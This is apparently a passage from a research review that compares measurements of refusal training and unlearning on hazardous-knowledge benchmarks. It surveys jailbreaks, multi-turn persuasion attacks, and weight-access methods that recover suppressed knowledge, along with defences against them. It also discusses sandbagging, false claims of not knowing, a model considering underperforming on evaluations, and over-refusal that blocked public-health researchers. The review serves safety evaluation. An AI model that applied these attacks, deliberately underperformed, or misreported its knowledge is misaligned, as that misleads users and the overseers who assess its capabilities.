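The 1.1-point rise in biology is within sampling error. Zhong and colleagues say they tested on 500 questions, and a score near 64% on that many has a standard error of about 2 points. Refusal training therefore seems to have had no measurable effect on biology and at most a slight one on cybersecurity.

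They don't say which scoring rule they used for WMDP. It was probably letter scoring, because their starting figures of 63.7% and 58.1% match those in the original WMDP experiments, which used that rule. If so, the test couldn't have registered a refusal, and the unchanged score is what one would expect if the model had learned only to say "I can't help with that".

Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to refuse questions about the Harry Potter books, then measured how closely its written answers matched the correct ones. A model that refused would score close to zero. The original model scored 32.1 out of 100, the refusal-trained model 31.0 and the DUET model 4.3. On a larger set of 500 questions, refusal training lowered the score only from 40.0 to 37.8. Refusal training evidently failed to make the model refuse most questions, even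 when the test allowed refusals.

It is unclear why refusal training failed. The retain data didn't cause the failure, since the score was 31.9 without it. The paper lists learning rates and training lengths for most of the methods but not for refusal training, so it's hard to rule out that the training was too light.

Zhong and colleagues also turned the Harry Potter questions into passages for the model to continue. After refusal training, the overlap with the correct text rose from 26.5 to 35.7. The model probably hadn't learned more about Harry Potter, because its score on general passages also rose, from 65.8 to 70.4. Training on short replies may have made its continuations more concise, which raises scores on this measure. But refusals learned on questions gave no protection when the same facts came up in a passage. DUET scored 7.1, and a version trained on passages scored 1.6. The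 researchers didn't run this test on WMDP material.

### Why other experiments found the opposite

Lee and colleagues' figure of 1.9% comes from text scoring, with refusals counted as wrong. Their test program let the model write up to 64 tokens, searched the reply for any of 16 refusal phrases, and looked for an answer letter only if it found none. The prompt ended with "Answer:" but lacked the instruction to reply with only a letter, which suppressed refusal in the November 2026 study.

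Preference tuning on refusals can lower accuracy even under letter scoring, so the scoring method alone doesn't determine whether accuracy survives. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used letter scoring and the same base model as Zhong and colleagues, but trained it with DPO on four-option questions in WMDP's format. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 64.4% to 27.9%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 49.7%.

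| | Zhong and colleagues | Łucki and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Training method | Refusal training | DPO | Refusal training |
| Hazardous training questions | 200 plain questions | About 10,000 written, with four options | 500, with four options |
| Retain data | 100 questions and answers | Harmless biology questions and general chat, half of the mixture | 7,089 general examples |
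| Scoring rule | Not stated, probably letter | Letter | Text, with refusals counted as wrong |
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% → 64.8% | 64.4% → 27.9% | 79.2% → 1.9% |
| General ability | 58.1% → 60.4% | 58.1% → 49.7% | 79.7% → 47.9% |

(The general-ability figures are for the whole of MMLU in the first two columns and for selected subjects in the last.)

The **scoring rule** is the only factor whose effect is partly arithmetic, because counting refusals as wrong lets a score fall so far below 25%. Lee and colleagues don't give letter scores for their refusal-trained models, so nobody can say how much of the fall comes from refusal and how much from a change in the model's ability to pick the answer.

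**Wording of the rejected answer.** In the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, the rejected reply for each hazardous question was the correct letter followed by the text of the option, such as "B. Rudyard Kipling". DPO therefore lowered the probability of the same token that letter scoring measures. Refusal training does not directly change the probability of one letter relative to another. This probably explains much of the difference between their result and DUET's, but it is an inference. The two experiments also differ in training method, question format and amount of data, and nobody has changed these one at a time.

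The low score didn't mean that the knowledge had gone, either, since Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the accuracy with later tests.

**Question format in training.** Refusals learned on plain questions might not transfer to four-option ones, and the continued Harry Potter passages show that transfer can fail. But format can't be the whole explanation. The DUET model learned from the same 200 plain questions, and its accuracy on WMDP fell to 29.4%, so the effect of a suitable training signal can evidently carry over from one format to the other.

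**Retain data.** The lack of harmless virology in Lee and colleagues' retain set helps explain their model's large loss of general ability. Retain data does not explain why hazardous accuracy stayed the same in DUET, where the retain set was the smallest of the three. Łucki and colleagues included harmless biology, but their model still lost 8.4 points on MMLU. Their questions, the MMLU questions and the WMDP questions all had the same layout, so the model may have learned to treat parts of that layout as a cue to decline. This is also a guess, since no experiment has isolated the effect.

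Zhong and Łucki both used Zephyr-7B, so the base model can't explain why their results differ. It probably doesn't explain Lee and colleagues' result either, because refusal training brought accuracy on hazardous questions below 8% on all five models they tried, although Zephyr wasn't one of them.

These results suggest that DUET's refusal training was weak and that its test could not detect the refusals it did produce. Lee and colleagues trained in the same format as the test and counted every refusal as a success. Researchers could settle most of this with a fairly inexpensive experiment. They would train copies of one base model on the same refusals, half the copies with plain questions and half with four-option ones, and then score every copy by letter, by text and by free answer. Until somebody does that, the claim that "refusal training reduces WMDP accuracy" has no definite meaning.

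### An "I don't know" model under several tests

In 2026 a researcher probed six publicly available versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained by a different method to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology. One was trained to say "I don't know", using the answer-preservation loss meant to protect its other answers.

Under letter scoring, this model got about 35% of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 73.2% for the original model. After correcting for guessing, the score fell from about 64% to about 14%. This drop is much larger than the one from refusal training in DUET, so "I don't know" training can change which letter a model picks. Fan and colleagues used the same method on the same base model with open scoring, and found the correct answer in 7% of replies, down from 70%.

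The training did serious damage elsewhere. The "I don't know" model scored 47% on MMLU, compared with the 63.8% that Yuan and colleagues measured for the original. It also refused none of the requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, while the original refused 98%. A developer who checked only WMDP would have judged the training a success and released a model that went along with most other harmful requests.

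The cause of this loss is unknown. One plausible explanation is that the training contained nothing to preserve ordinary refusals. In Fan and colleagues' version of the method, the retain set was general encyclopaedia text, which would do little to keep a model refusing harmful requests. If so, adding some refused requests to the retain set should help, but the probes didn't test this.

#### What a recovered score is worth

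The researcher then tried to restore the lost accuracy. Removing a direction in the activations associated with the forgotten material raised the "I don't know" model's accuracy from 34.9% to 42.1%, recovering 19% of what it had lost. Fine-tuning on school maths raised it from 35.2% to 40.4%, while the model's MMLU score fell by another 6 points. The RMU version recovered far more, reaching 53.9% with the first method and 69.5% with the second. This doesn't prove that the "I don't know" model had lost the knowledge more thoroughly, since it may just have been too damaged to recover.

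Removing a direction can lead a model to choose the correct answer letter without recovering the knowledge behind it. The researcher examined what two of the models wrote on questions where the removal had changed a wrong letter to the correct one.

| | Text supports the answer | Correct letter, but no support in the text | Text contradicts the letter or is incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
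| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| RMU variant, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| RMU variant, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Fewer than half of the newly correct letters came with an explanation that supported them. As a rough illustration, RMU's 26-point gain from removing a direction would shrink to about 10 points if it included only answers the model could explain. This discount may be too harsh, because the comparison rows show that both unlearned models often wrote contradictory text even on questions they had got right all along. The original Llama did so in only about 7% of its replies, so part of the problem lies in the unlearned models themselves.

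NPO is the extreme case. Removing a direction raised the NPO model's accuracy at choosing answer letters from 26.6% to 56.4%, but the model produced incoherent text in response to any question. It is of little use to an attacker in that state, though its letter choices suggest that some trace of the knowledge remains. The samples were small, and the researcher didn't check the "I don't know" model's explanations in this way, but the results show that a jump in multiple-choice accuracy can overstate how much usable knowledge has come back.

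### A measurement protocol

The following checks would catch most of the misreadings above. All of them apply to the model before training as well as after it.

1. Score the same hazardous questions by letter, by text with the options shown, and by free answer. State the exact prompt, especially whether it demands a bare letter.
2. For written replies, report the shares that are right, wrong, refused and incoherent. Do not fold refusals into the wrong answers.
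3. Compare letter scores with 25%, not with zero. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, random guessing gives between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 19 tests out of 20.
4. Test at least one format that the training didn't use, such as passages to continue.
5. Check harmless questions from the same field, a general task that requires writing, and refusals of unrelated harmful requests. MMLU covers none of these well.
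6. Read a sample of the explanations behind correct letters, and check wrong answers for usable hazardous detail.
7. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report the spread.
8. Treat a high letter score as good evidence that the knowledge is still there. Treat a low one as a reason to try recovering it, because the training may only have changed which letter the model picks.

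## Testing declined questions under rephrasing, follow-up and attack

A model that refuses a repeated or reworded question can still answer it in response to an argument, a jailbreak or changes to its weights, so a test result means little unless we know how hard the tester tried to get an answer.

### The same question again, and in other words

Chat models generate text partly at random, so they can refuse a question once and answer the same question the next time. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six commercial models, then repeated the refused prompts four times each, except for those in the most harmful group. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the refused prompts received both refusals and answers.

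Small rates like these add up. If a model answers with probability *p* on any one attempt, the chance of at least one answer in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model has a 5% chance of answering a declined question on each attempt (*p* = 5%), it has a 40% chance of answering at least once in ten independent attempts. A researcher who tried ten paraphrases of each question and counted any answer as a failure would therefore see 40% of refusals fail even if rewording had no effect. To measure the effect of rewording, the test also has to repeat the original wording ten times.

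Few tests have that control. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that prompts they call "soft paraphrase" got past 15 commercial models 29% of the time, the second-highest rate among their prompt types. But they chose many of their prompts for being hard to refuse, and they don't compare this rate with the rate for the same requests in their original wording. The result shows that reworded requests often succeed, but not how much the rewording contributed.

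In one experiment in Jordan's study, 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, were rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries. This wasn't a paraphrase test, because the rewriting changed what the user was asking for, and Jordan says that a control which keeps this fixed remains to be run. The result does suggest that refusals depend heavily on what the answer would be used for. That is good news for over-refusal but less so for hazardous questions, because WMDP-style questions are requests for facts, which are closer to explanations than to instructions. The experiment left out the most harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how the models would treat such questions.

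Jordan says refusals can change with phrasing even when the content stays the same, citing a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko and Flammarion on whether refusal training carries over to the past tense. A developer could check this with little effort by asking about each hazardous fact in several wordings, tenses and languages, and repeating the original question as a control.

### Asking whether the model is sure

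The mildest follow-up to "I don't know" is to ask whether the model really doesn't know. In *Unlearners Can Lie* (May 2026), Gu and colleagues applied this test to models treated with nine methods. One is "I don't know" training with the answer-preservation loss. Three (RMU, BLUR and ME+GD) scramble the model's internal representation of hazardous text or flatten its predictions about it. The other five (NPO, reversed training and variants of the two) make the hazardous answer less likely.

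The researchers asked models roughly 1,200 of WMDP's biology questions without answer options and recorded the *rejection rate*, the share of questions that a model declined or said it couldn't answer. After each refusal, they asked the model whether it was really sure it didn't know. The refusal counted as surviving if the model said yes or refused again. ReVa, in the table below, is the researchers' own method.

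| Model and training | Refused at first | Refusals that survived | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 1.9% | 83% | 1.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 1.4% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, BLUR | 8.8% | 76% | 6.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, ME+GD | 3.6% | 87% | 3.1% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 41% | 26.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU then ReVa | 60.9% | 75% | 45.4% |
| Zephyr-7B, BLUR then ReVa | 64.3% | 98% | 63.0% |
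| Llama-3-8B, original | 5.9% | 94% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, "I don't know" training | 15.0% | 35% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, reversed training with a retain term | 0.2% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, two variants of NPO | 0% | none to test | 0% |

(The paper's text calls the second model Qwen3-8B. Its MMLU score of 63.8% before training is the same as the one Yuan and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the table's caption, which names Llama, is probably right.)

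"I don't know" training raised Llama's rejection rate from 5.9% to 15.0%, but the model maintained only about a third of those refusals after one polite follow-up question, leaving it refusing slightly less often than the original. Its accuracy on the four-option questions barely changed, falling from 71.1% to 70.7%. In the 2026 probe of public models, by contrast, a version of Llama trained with the same loss scored about 35%, so knowing which method a developer used reveals little about how strongly they applied it.

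The smallest rejection rates in the table are close to noise. The researchers detected refusals by matching phrases, a method that wrongly flagged 2.3% of ordinary replies when checked against another model's judgement. A rate of 1.4% could therefore consist entirely of false alarms, which makes the survival figure beside it meaningless. Clearly, though, the methods that scramble or suppress the answer rarely lead a model to admit ignorance, even when the prompt tells it to refuse if it isn't confident.

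The follow-up is a yes-or-no question, so a model can fail this test by dropping its claim of ignorance without revealing the answer. The examples that Gu and colleagues describe from their "I don't know" training set are open refusals to discuss the subject, so if a model learned to decline a topic and then won't confirm that it doesn't know, its response may be accurate. The survival rate is therefore better evidence about consistency than about security. The low rate of first refusals may be partly due to question format, since the researchers trained on four-option questions and tested on open ones.

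Gu and colleagues think "I don't know" training is superficial. In their preliminary experiments, it taught the model to connect certain wordings with the phrase "I don't know", and it often failed on reworded questions about the same material. They give no figures, so this is an observation more than a result. It is consistent with Xue and colleagues' finding that their model refused harmless questions less often as the wording moved away from the training examples.

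"I don't know" training also cut Zephyr's score for following instructions from 99% to 27%, although its MMLU score fell by only one point. Llama's score for following instructions stayed at 100%.

### ReVa

ReVa (refusal-vector alignment) is meant to make a model that has lost access to hazardous knowledge say that it doesn't know. While RMU pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random direction, ReVa pushes them towards the state the model is in when it is about to say "I don't know". To find that state, Gu and colleagues gave an RMU-trained model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain, and averaged its activations just before each reply. They then trained a small part of the model to reach a similar state on hazardous biology, with a retain term on general text.

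ReVa training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for "I don't know" training. Among the models that had already gone through RMU, the two methods produced about the same share of first refusals, but 75% of refusals held after the follow-up with ReVa, compared with 41% with "I don't know" training. With ReVa, accuracy on hazardous questions was 30.6%. Its MMLU score was 57.6%, compared with 58.5% for the original model.

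ReVa works only after RMU or a similar method that scrambles the model's internal representations. Applied directly to the original Zephyr, it left accuracy on hazardous questions at 64.7% and the rejection rate at 2.4%. ReVa therefore seems to change how a model responds to questions it can't answer correctly, and another method must first make it unable to answer them.

Gu and colleagues also asked reworded follow-up questions over five rounds. The ReVa model's refusal rate fell from 64.0% to 51.5%, 41.2%, 31.8% and finally 25.5%. It lost about a fifth of its remaining refusals each round, with no sign of levelling off. The answers it gives when it stops refusing may be of little use, since it does only slightly better than guessing on the four-option questions. A model with its knowledge intact would be much more dangerous if its refusals declined at that rate.

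### Asking for less after a refusal

Jordan's main experiment tested a tactic from social psychology in which someone makes a large request, gets refused, and then asks for less. It used nine commercial models through their providers' public interfaces, with the providers' safety layers switched on, so it tested those layers as well as the models' own refusals.

On 60 opinion questions about types of institution, Anthropic's Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the smaller requests when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger one. Three other Anthropic models also answered more often after refusing. The answer rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

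On requests for usable content, the tactic made none of the six models tested significantly more willing to answer, and Opus 5 became less willing, by 13 points. Jordan took these prompts from public test sets, using ones that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most asked for things like instructions or code. The result is reassuring, but the experiment tested only one tactic, excluded the most harmful prompts and ran each conversation only once. Other kinds of persuasion do work. Jordan cites a study of 126,000 conversations by Meincke and colleagues, in which seven persuasion techniques raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35% to 51% on average.

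In Jordan's tests, asking a harmless factual question first made all nine models less willing to answer the opinion question, by 4 to 35 points. Using that conversation as the baseline instead of the direct question would have made the tactic look more effective than it was and changed the conclusion for five of the nine models.

### Longer conversations with commercial models

Most safety tests send one prompt and grade one reply. Conley and Chang sent each of 15 models 2,006 single prompts and also made 6,986 attempts in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded for some of the models.

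| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but conversational attacks succeed against it more than twice as often. Success depends far more on the model than on the tactic. Averaged over all the models, the five conversational tactics succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time, but for each tactic the best and worst models differed by at least 79 percentage points. Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok, and someone using a product built on Grok might not know whether reasoning is on.

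However, the two columns don't isolate the effect of a longer conversation. Amazon's Nova models did better in conversation than on single prompts. This is odd, because an attacker could always open a conversation with the single prompt, so the two tests probably contained different requests. The conversation figures are also less precise than the number of attempts suggests, because each model had only about 97 conversations, with nearly five attempts in each.

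Conley and Chang cite a 2025 multilingual study by Singhania and colleagues for the finding that models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after a single prompt. Jordan, however, cites the same study for the finding that attacks succeeded in only 6.6% of conversations where the model's first reply was a refusal, down from 54.7%. The lower rate doesn't prove that an early refusal protects the rest of the conversation, because the requests that models refuse immediately may be the ones they recognise most easily.

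Cisco tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product adds. Its prompts also covered every kind of harm, including profanity and hate speech, so the table doesn't measure how often these models answer hazardous questions.

Two months later, the press carried more specific claims about biology. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline success rate of 88% is probably not specific to biological weapons, because it matches the figure for Grok 4.1 Fast in Cisco's May report, which covers all types of harm. The article names consumer chatbots, but Cisco's published figures are for models without a product's filters, so the article is weak evidence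 about complete products. It also reports a harmful case of over-refusal, in which Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

### What a jailbreak costs

A success rate depends on which attacks the testers tried. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI instead estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models.

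Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) against either model for less than an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Earlier models from their developers, xAI and Google, also did badly in Cisco's conversations.

FAR.AI set out to rank safeguards, so these results probably reflect filters and monitoring as well as the models' own refusals, and they can't show how much refusal training contributed. The $14,000 figure also marks only how far the search went, so a better-funded or luckier attacker might still succeed. But the gap between the models is too large to dismiss. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also proposes a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences developers already use, so the weaker results aren't due to a lack of known defences.

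### When the tester has the weights

Prompting alone can't show whether training has removed a model's knowledge or only suppressed it. Łucki and colleagues (2024) therefore assumed full access to the model. They compared three methods on Zephyr-7B: DPO towards refusals, RMU and NPO. They tested each trained model on WMDP's biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%. The table shows each trained model's accuracy on these hazardous questions under ordinary questioning and under five attempts to recover the knowledge.

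| Test | DPO | RMU | NPO | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questioning | 27.9% | 29.9% | 29.5% | Prompts |
| Reading the answer from the middle layers | 48.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | Weights |
| Adversarial text before the question | 49.0% | 53.9% | 46.0% | Weights to find the text, prompts to use it |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 50.4% | 54.0% | 40.4% | Weights |
| Removing directions from the activations | 50.7% | 64.7% | 45.1% | Weights |
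| Brief further training | 57.3% | 62.4% | 47.4% | Weights, or a fine-tuning service |

DPO appears to have worked best under ordinary questioning. But every test restored 56% to 81% of the accuracy it had lost, bringing it back to between 48% and 57%. (Accuracy after the first recovery test is 48.2% in the paper's table but 56% in its text.) DPO also damaged general ability the most, with an MMLU score of 49.7%, compared with 57.1% for RMU and 52.1% for NPO.

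RMU's results vary much more. Almost nothing could be read from its middle layers. DPO left the answer fairly easy to find there, which fits the earlier evidence that training on refusals mainly changes how a reply begins. But removing certain directions from RMU's activations restored all of its lost accuracy. NPO held up best in the other four tests, never regaining much more than half of its lost accuracy, although the NPO models in other experiments often wrote gibberish.

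Reading the middle layers, adding text to the prompt, deleting weights and removing directions can't teach a model any biology, so if accuracy rises under one of these, the model must already have contained the information. Further training is more ambiguous, because the figures in the table come from training on a few hazardous examples, which could have taught the model something new. To rule this out, Łucki and colleagues also trained the models on a handful of harmless biology questions. Hazardous accuracy still rose to 57.0% for DPO, 61.6% for RMU and 52.7% for NPO, and MMLU scores fell by less than 2 points.

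These scores count correct letters on multiple-choice questions, so they probably overstate how much usable knowledge came back. With the adversarial text added, the RMU model could discuss the questions again, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident.

The adversarial text is the most worrying result for a company that keeps its weights private, because anyone who obtained such a text could paste it into a prompt. It also weakens the evidence from Li and colleagues' automated search for jailbreaks, which had produced only gibberish from an RMU-trained model. The later search succeeded after the researchers adapted it to the defence, so standard attacks alone are not a hard test.

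Zephyr-7B is a small model from 2023, and DPO's weakness here may partly reflect this particular recipe.

### Refusals that survive the loss of one signal

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that six kinds of jailbreak all weakened the main refusal direction in a model's activations, by up to 83%. They call a model that relies on this one direction "fail-open", like a lock that opens when the power goes out.

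Their remedy is to give the model backup directions for refusing. They find the direction the model uses to refuse, block it, and train the model on harmful requests until it can refuse without that direction. Then they find the direction it now uses, block both, and train again, for ten rounds in total. They also train the model to stay close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests and on harmless questions that look harmful.

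The table shows the average success rate of the six kinds of jailbreak and the share of harmless look-alike questions that each model answered.

| Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded, before and after | Look-alikes answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% |
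| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% |

With the new method, jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across the five models. The best rival defence, which trains the model to resist disturbances to its activations, averaged 2.1%, and the difference isn't statistically significant. The stronger argument for the new method is that it preserved more helpfulness. Its models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 77.6% for that rival. Even so, over-refusal rose and conversational quality fell slightly on four of the five models. One kind of jailbreak still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, far above the average.

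The comparison included Qi and colleagues' safety recovery examples, in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer. Jailbreaks succeeded against this defence an average of 11.1% of the time across five models, mostly because it barely helped Gemma-2-9B. The average for the other four models was 4.0%.

To test the spare directions, Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from the trained Llama-3-8B at once, and harmful replies rose only from 0% to 1%. The same test raised harmful replies to 97% in a version whose training had blocked only the latest direction in each round. The model seems to have learned several ways to refuse, though probably not ten, since the last five directions were hardly active on harmful prompts. This training defends better against attacks on the refusal direction than the method in Labunets' study, which varies the first word of each refusal. But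 the tests used general harmful requests, and the training does not remove hazardous knowledge.

### Changing how the model reads the question

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, start from the idea that ordinary safety training changes what a model does with a harmful request but hardly changes how it represents the request internally, so a disguised version can avoid refusal. Their method, LIRA, trains the model to represent a disguised harmful request the same way as a plain one it would refuse. In the Kipling example, the later layers should receive the same representation from an oddly spelled question about "If" as from the ordinary question. To achieve this, they block the parts of the training signal that would directly adjust how the model processes its reply.

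An extended version of LIRA trains two groups of layers within the model against each other. One group learns new ways to represent harmful requests that get past the defence, and the other learns to neutralise these representations. On Gemma-2-9B, an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded 57.1% of the time against the original model, 19.0% against basic LIRA, and 1.5% against the extended version. The extended version refused no harmless requests in the test, and its MMLU score hardly changed.

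A stronger attack, which bypasses ordinary text and requires access to the model's weights, still succeeded 49.2% of the time against one of the better defences, compared with 95.3% against the original model.

For hazardous cybersecurity questions, the researchers used a variant of LIRA in which a classifier identifies hazardous requests. It reduced accuracy about as much as RMU did, by about 21 points on Gemma and 22 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 24 and 19 for RMU. LIRA did better in free text, where it made the correct answers far less likely than RMU did and didn't produce strings of nonsense, as RMU did.

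Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that LIRA doesn't stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model, because the model may still contain the knowledge in a form it can't express. Filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data avoids that problem, since there is much less for the attacker to recover.

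## Choosing between an open refusal and a claim not to know

Training a model to say "I won't answer that" takes about as much effort as training it to say "I don't know", and the two responses score the same on a test that counts every declined question as a success. Unlike an open refusal, though, "I don't know" leads the user to believe that the model lacks the answer, which may be false.

"I don't know" is true if the model never learned the fact, and close enough to true if unlearning has removed it. The claim is often false if training has changed only what the model says, since much of the knowledge may still be recoverable, as it was in the tests by Łucki and colleagues.

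### The case for professing ignorance

An open refusal reveals what information the developer wants to protect. If a model names the author of "Ozymandias" but won't name the author of "If", the user learns that the developer wants to protect the answer about "If". Someone with a long list of technical questions could likewise use refusals to find out which steps the developer considers dangerous.

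A small calculation shows how much a declined question reveals. Suppose 1% of a user's questions touch protected material and the model declines 95% of those. It also declines a share *f* of harmless questions in the same words. Then

P(protected | declined) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × *f*)

If the model openly refuses 5% of harmless questions, a refusal raises the chance that the question was protected from 1% to 16%. If it says "I don't know" to 30% of harmless questions because it has real gaps in its knowledge, that answer raises the chance only from 1% to 3%.

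The advantage of claiming ignorance shrinks as models improve, because better models have fewer real gaps in their knowledge. If a model claims ignorance on only 1% of harmless questions, the chance that any given claim of ignorance is false rises to 49%. Claiming not to know something a model should know is more conspicuous than openly refusing to answer.

The better argument for "I don't know" applies to models that really have lost the knowledge. Such a model tends to invent answers, so "I don't know" is safer as well as accurate. "I won't tell you" would be misleading because it implies that the model still has the knowledge. Gu and colleagues designed their ReVa method for this situation.

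### The case against

If the model still has the knowledge, its claim not to know is false, and ordinary users are the most likely to be harmed by it. A nurse who reads "I can't discuss that" knows to look elsewhere or ask for access, but one who reads "I don't know" may conclude that nobody knows, or that the question was a poor one. Over-refusal also becomes harder for the developer to notice and correct, because users complain about refusals they think are unjustified, but few will complain that a model didn't know one fact about a virus.

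Evaluators have the same problem with higher stakes. A company decides which safeguards a model needs partly by measuring what it can do, and a model trained to claim ignorance will look less capable than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports a mild version of this problem. Anthropic ran some of its biology tests on a variant without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. On a small fraction of the tasks, even that variant sometimes considered refusing or underperforming. Anthropic judged that this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. A developer that had trained its model to claim ignorance would find that judgement much harder to make.

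Training a model to falsely claim not to know about hazardous subjects may also lead it to misreport what it knows about others. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Yuan and colleagues found that quiz scores fell after "I don't know" training, but this could also happen if the model had merely learned to give that reply to short questions. A fair test would check whether the same model also became less truthful about other things, such as its own mistakes or its confidence in an answer.

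An open refusal can provide much of the secrecy of a false claim not to know. A model can say "I don't answer questions about who wrote particular poems", which doesn't reveal whether it knows about Kipling. The drawback is over-refusal, because the wider the declared topic, the more harmless questions the model has to refuse to make the statement true.

### What the developers' documents require

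OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets a default that the model should not mislead people. In the October 2025 version, this covers both making untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A false "I don't know" breaks the default because, unlike an open refusal, it hides the fact that the model is withholding an answer.

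However, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and an explicit instruction from the company, a developer building on the model or the user can override this default rule. In one of the document's examples, a developer tells a chatbot called Fred to say it doesn't know, or to deflect, if anyone asks whether it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI marks "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as the correct reply, but warns that using a model's output to mislead people may violate its usage policies. By the same reasoning, a developer could presumably instruct a model to feign ignorance of a hazardous subject. The rule forbids a model to do so without such an instruction.

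OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) summarises a further revision on 29 October, which reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. That revision also changed some default behaviours, so the 2025 wording of the exception may no longer apply. The direction of these changes offers little support for training a model to feign ignorance.

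Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and plays a large part in training. Under it, Claude should either do its best on a task it helps with or make clear where it is falling short. It should not engage in "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a worse answer on purpose while implying that it is the best available. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it should be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". The blogger thezvi quotes this passage with approval in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

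A false "I don't know" fits that description of sandbagging fairly well, since it presents a withheld answer as the limit of the model's ability. Because the model is allowed to keep its reasons private, it can refuse without explaining which part of a question is dangerous, which partly addresses the worry about signalling.

### The undisclosed limits on Claude Fable 5

Five months later, Anthropic tested the boundaries of its own principle with Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. The system card disclosed that the company was limiting the model's help with building frontier language models, for example with pretraining pipelines or AI chip design. According to the original wording, reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the user would see no notice, and Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Anthropic would instead make the answers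 less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or using small additions to its weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Fable 5's restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, by contrast, openly sent users to a less capable model. Anthropic said it introduced the new limits to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of service, which already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. Secrecy has a practical advantage here, because people don't try to get around limits they haven't noticed.

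Fortune (2026) reported on 10 June that critics objected, saying a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them it won't. Secretly weakening an answer is arguably worse than falsely claiming not to know, because the user may build on the weakened answer instead of looking for one elsewhere.

Anthropic reversed the policy the same day. It apologised in a statement to Wired, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). The revised system card, dated 11 June, describes a visible safeguard in place of the hidden one. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request now goes to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told which model replied. For developers who call the model directly, the API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but they can choose to have another model answer.

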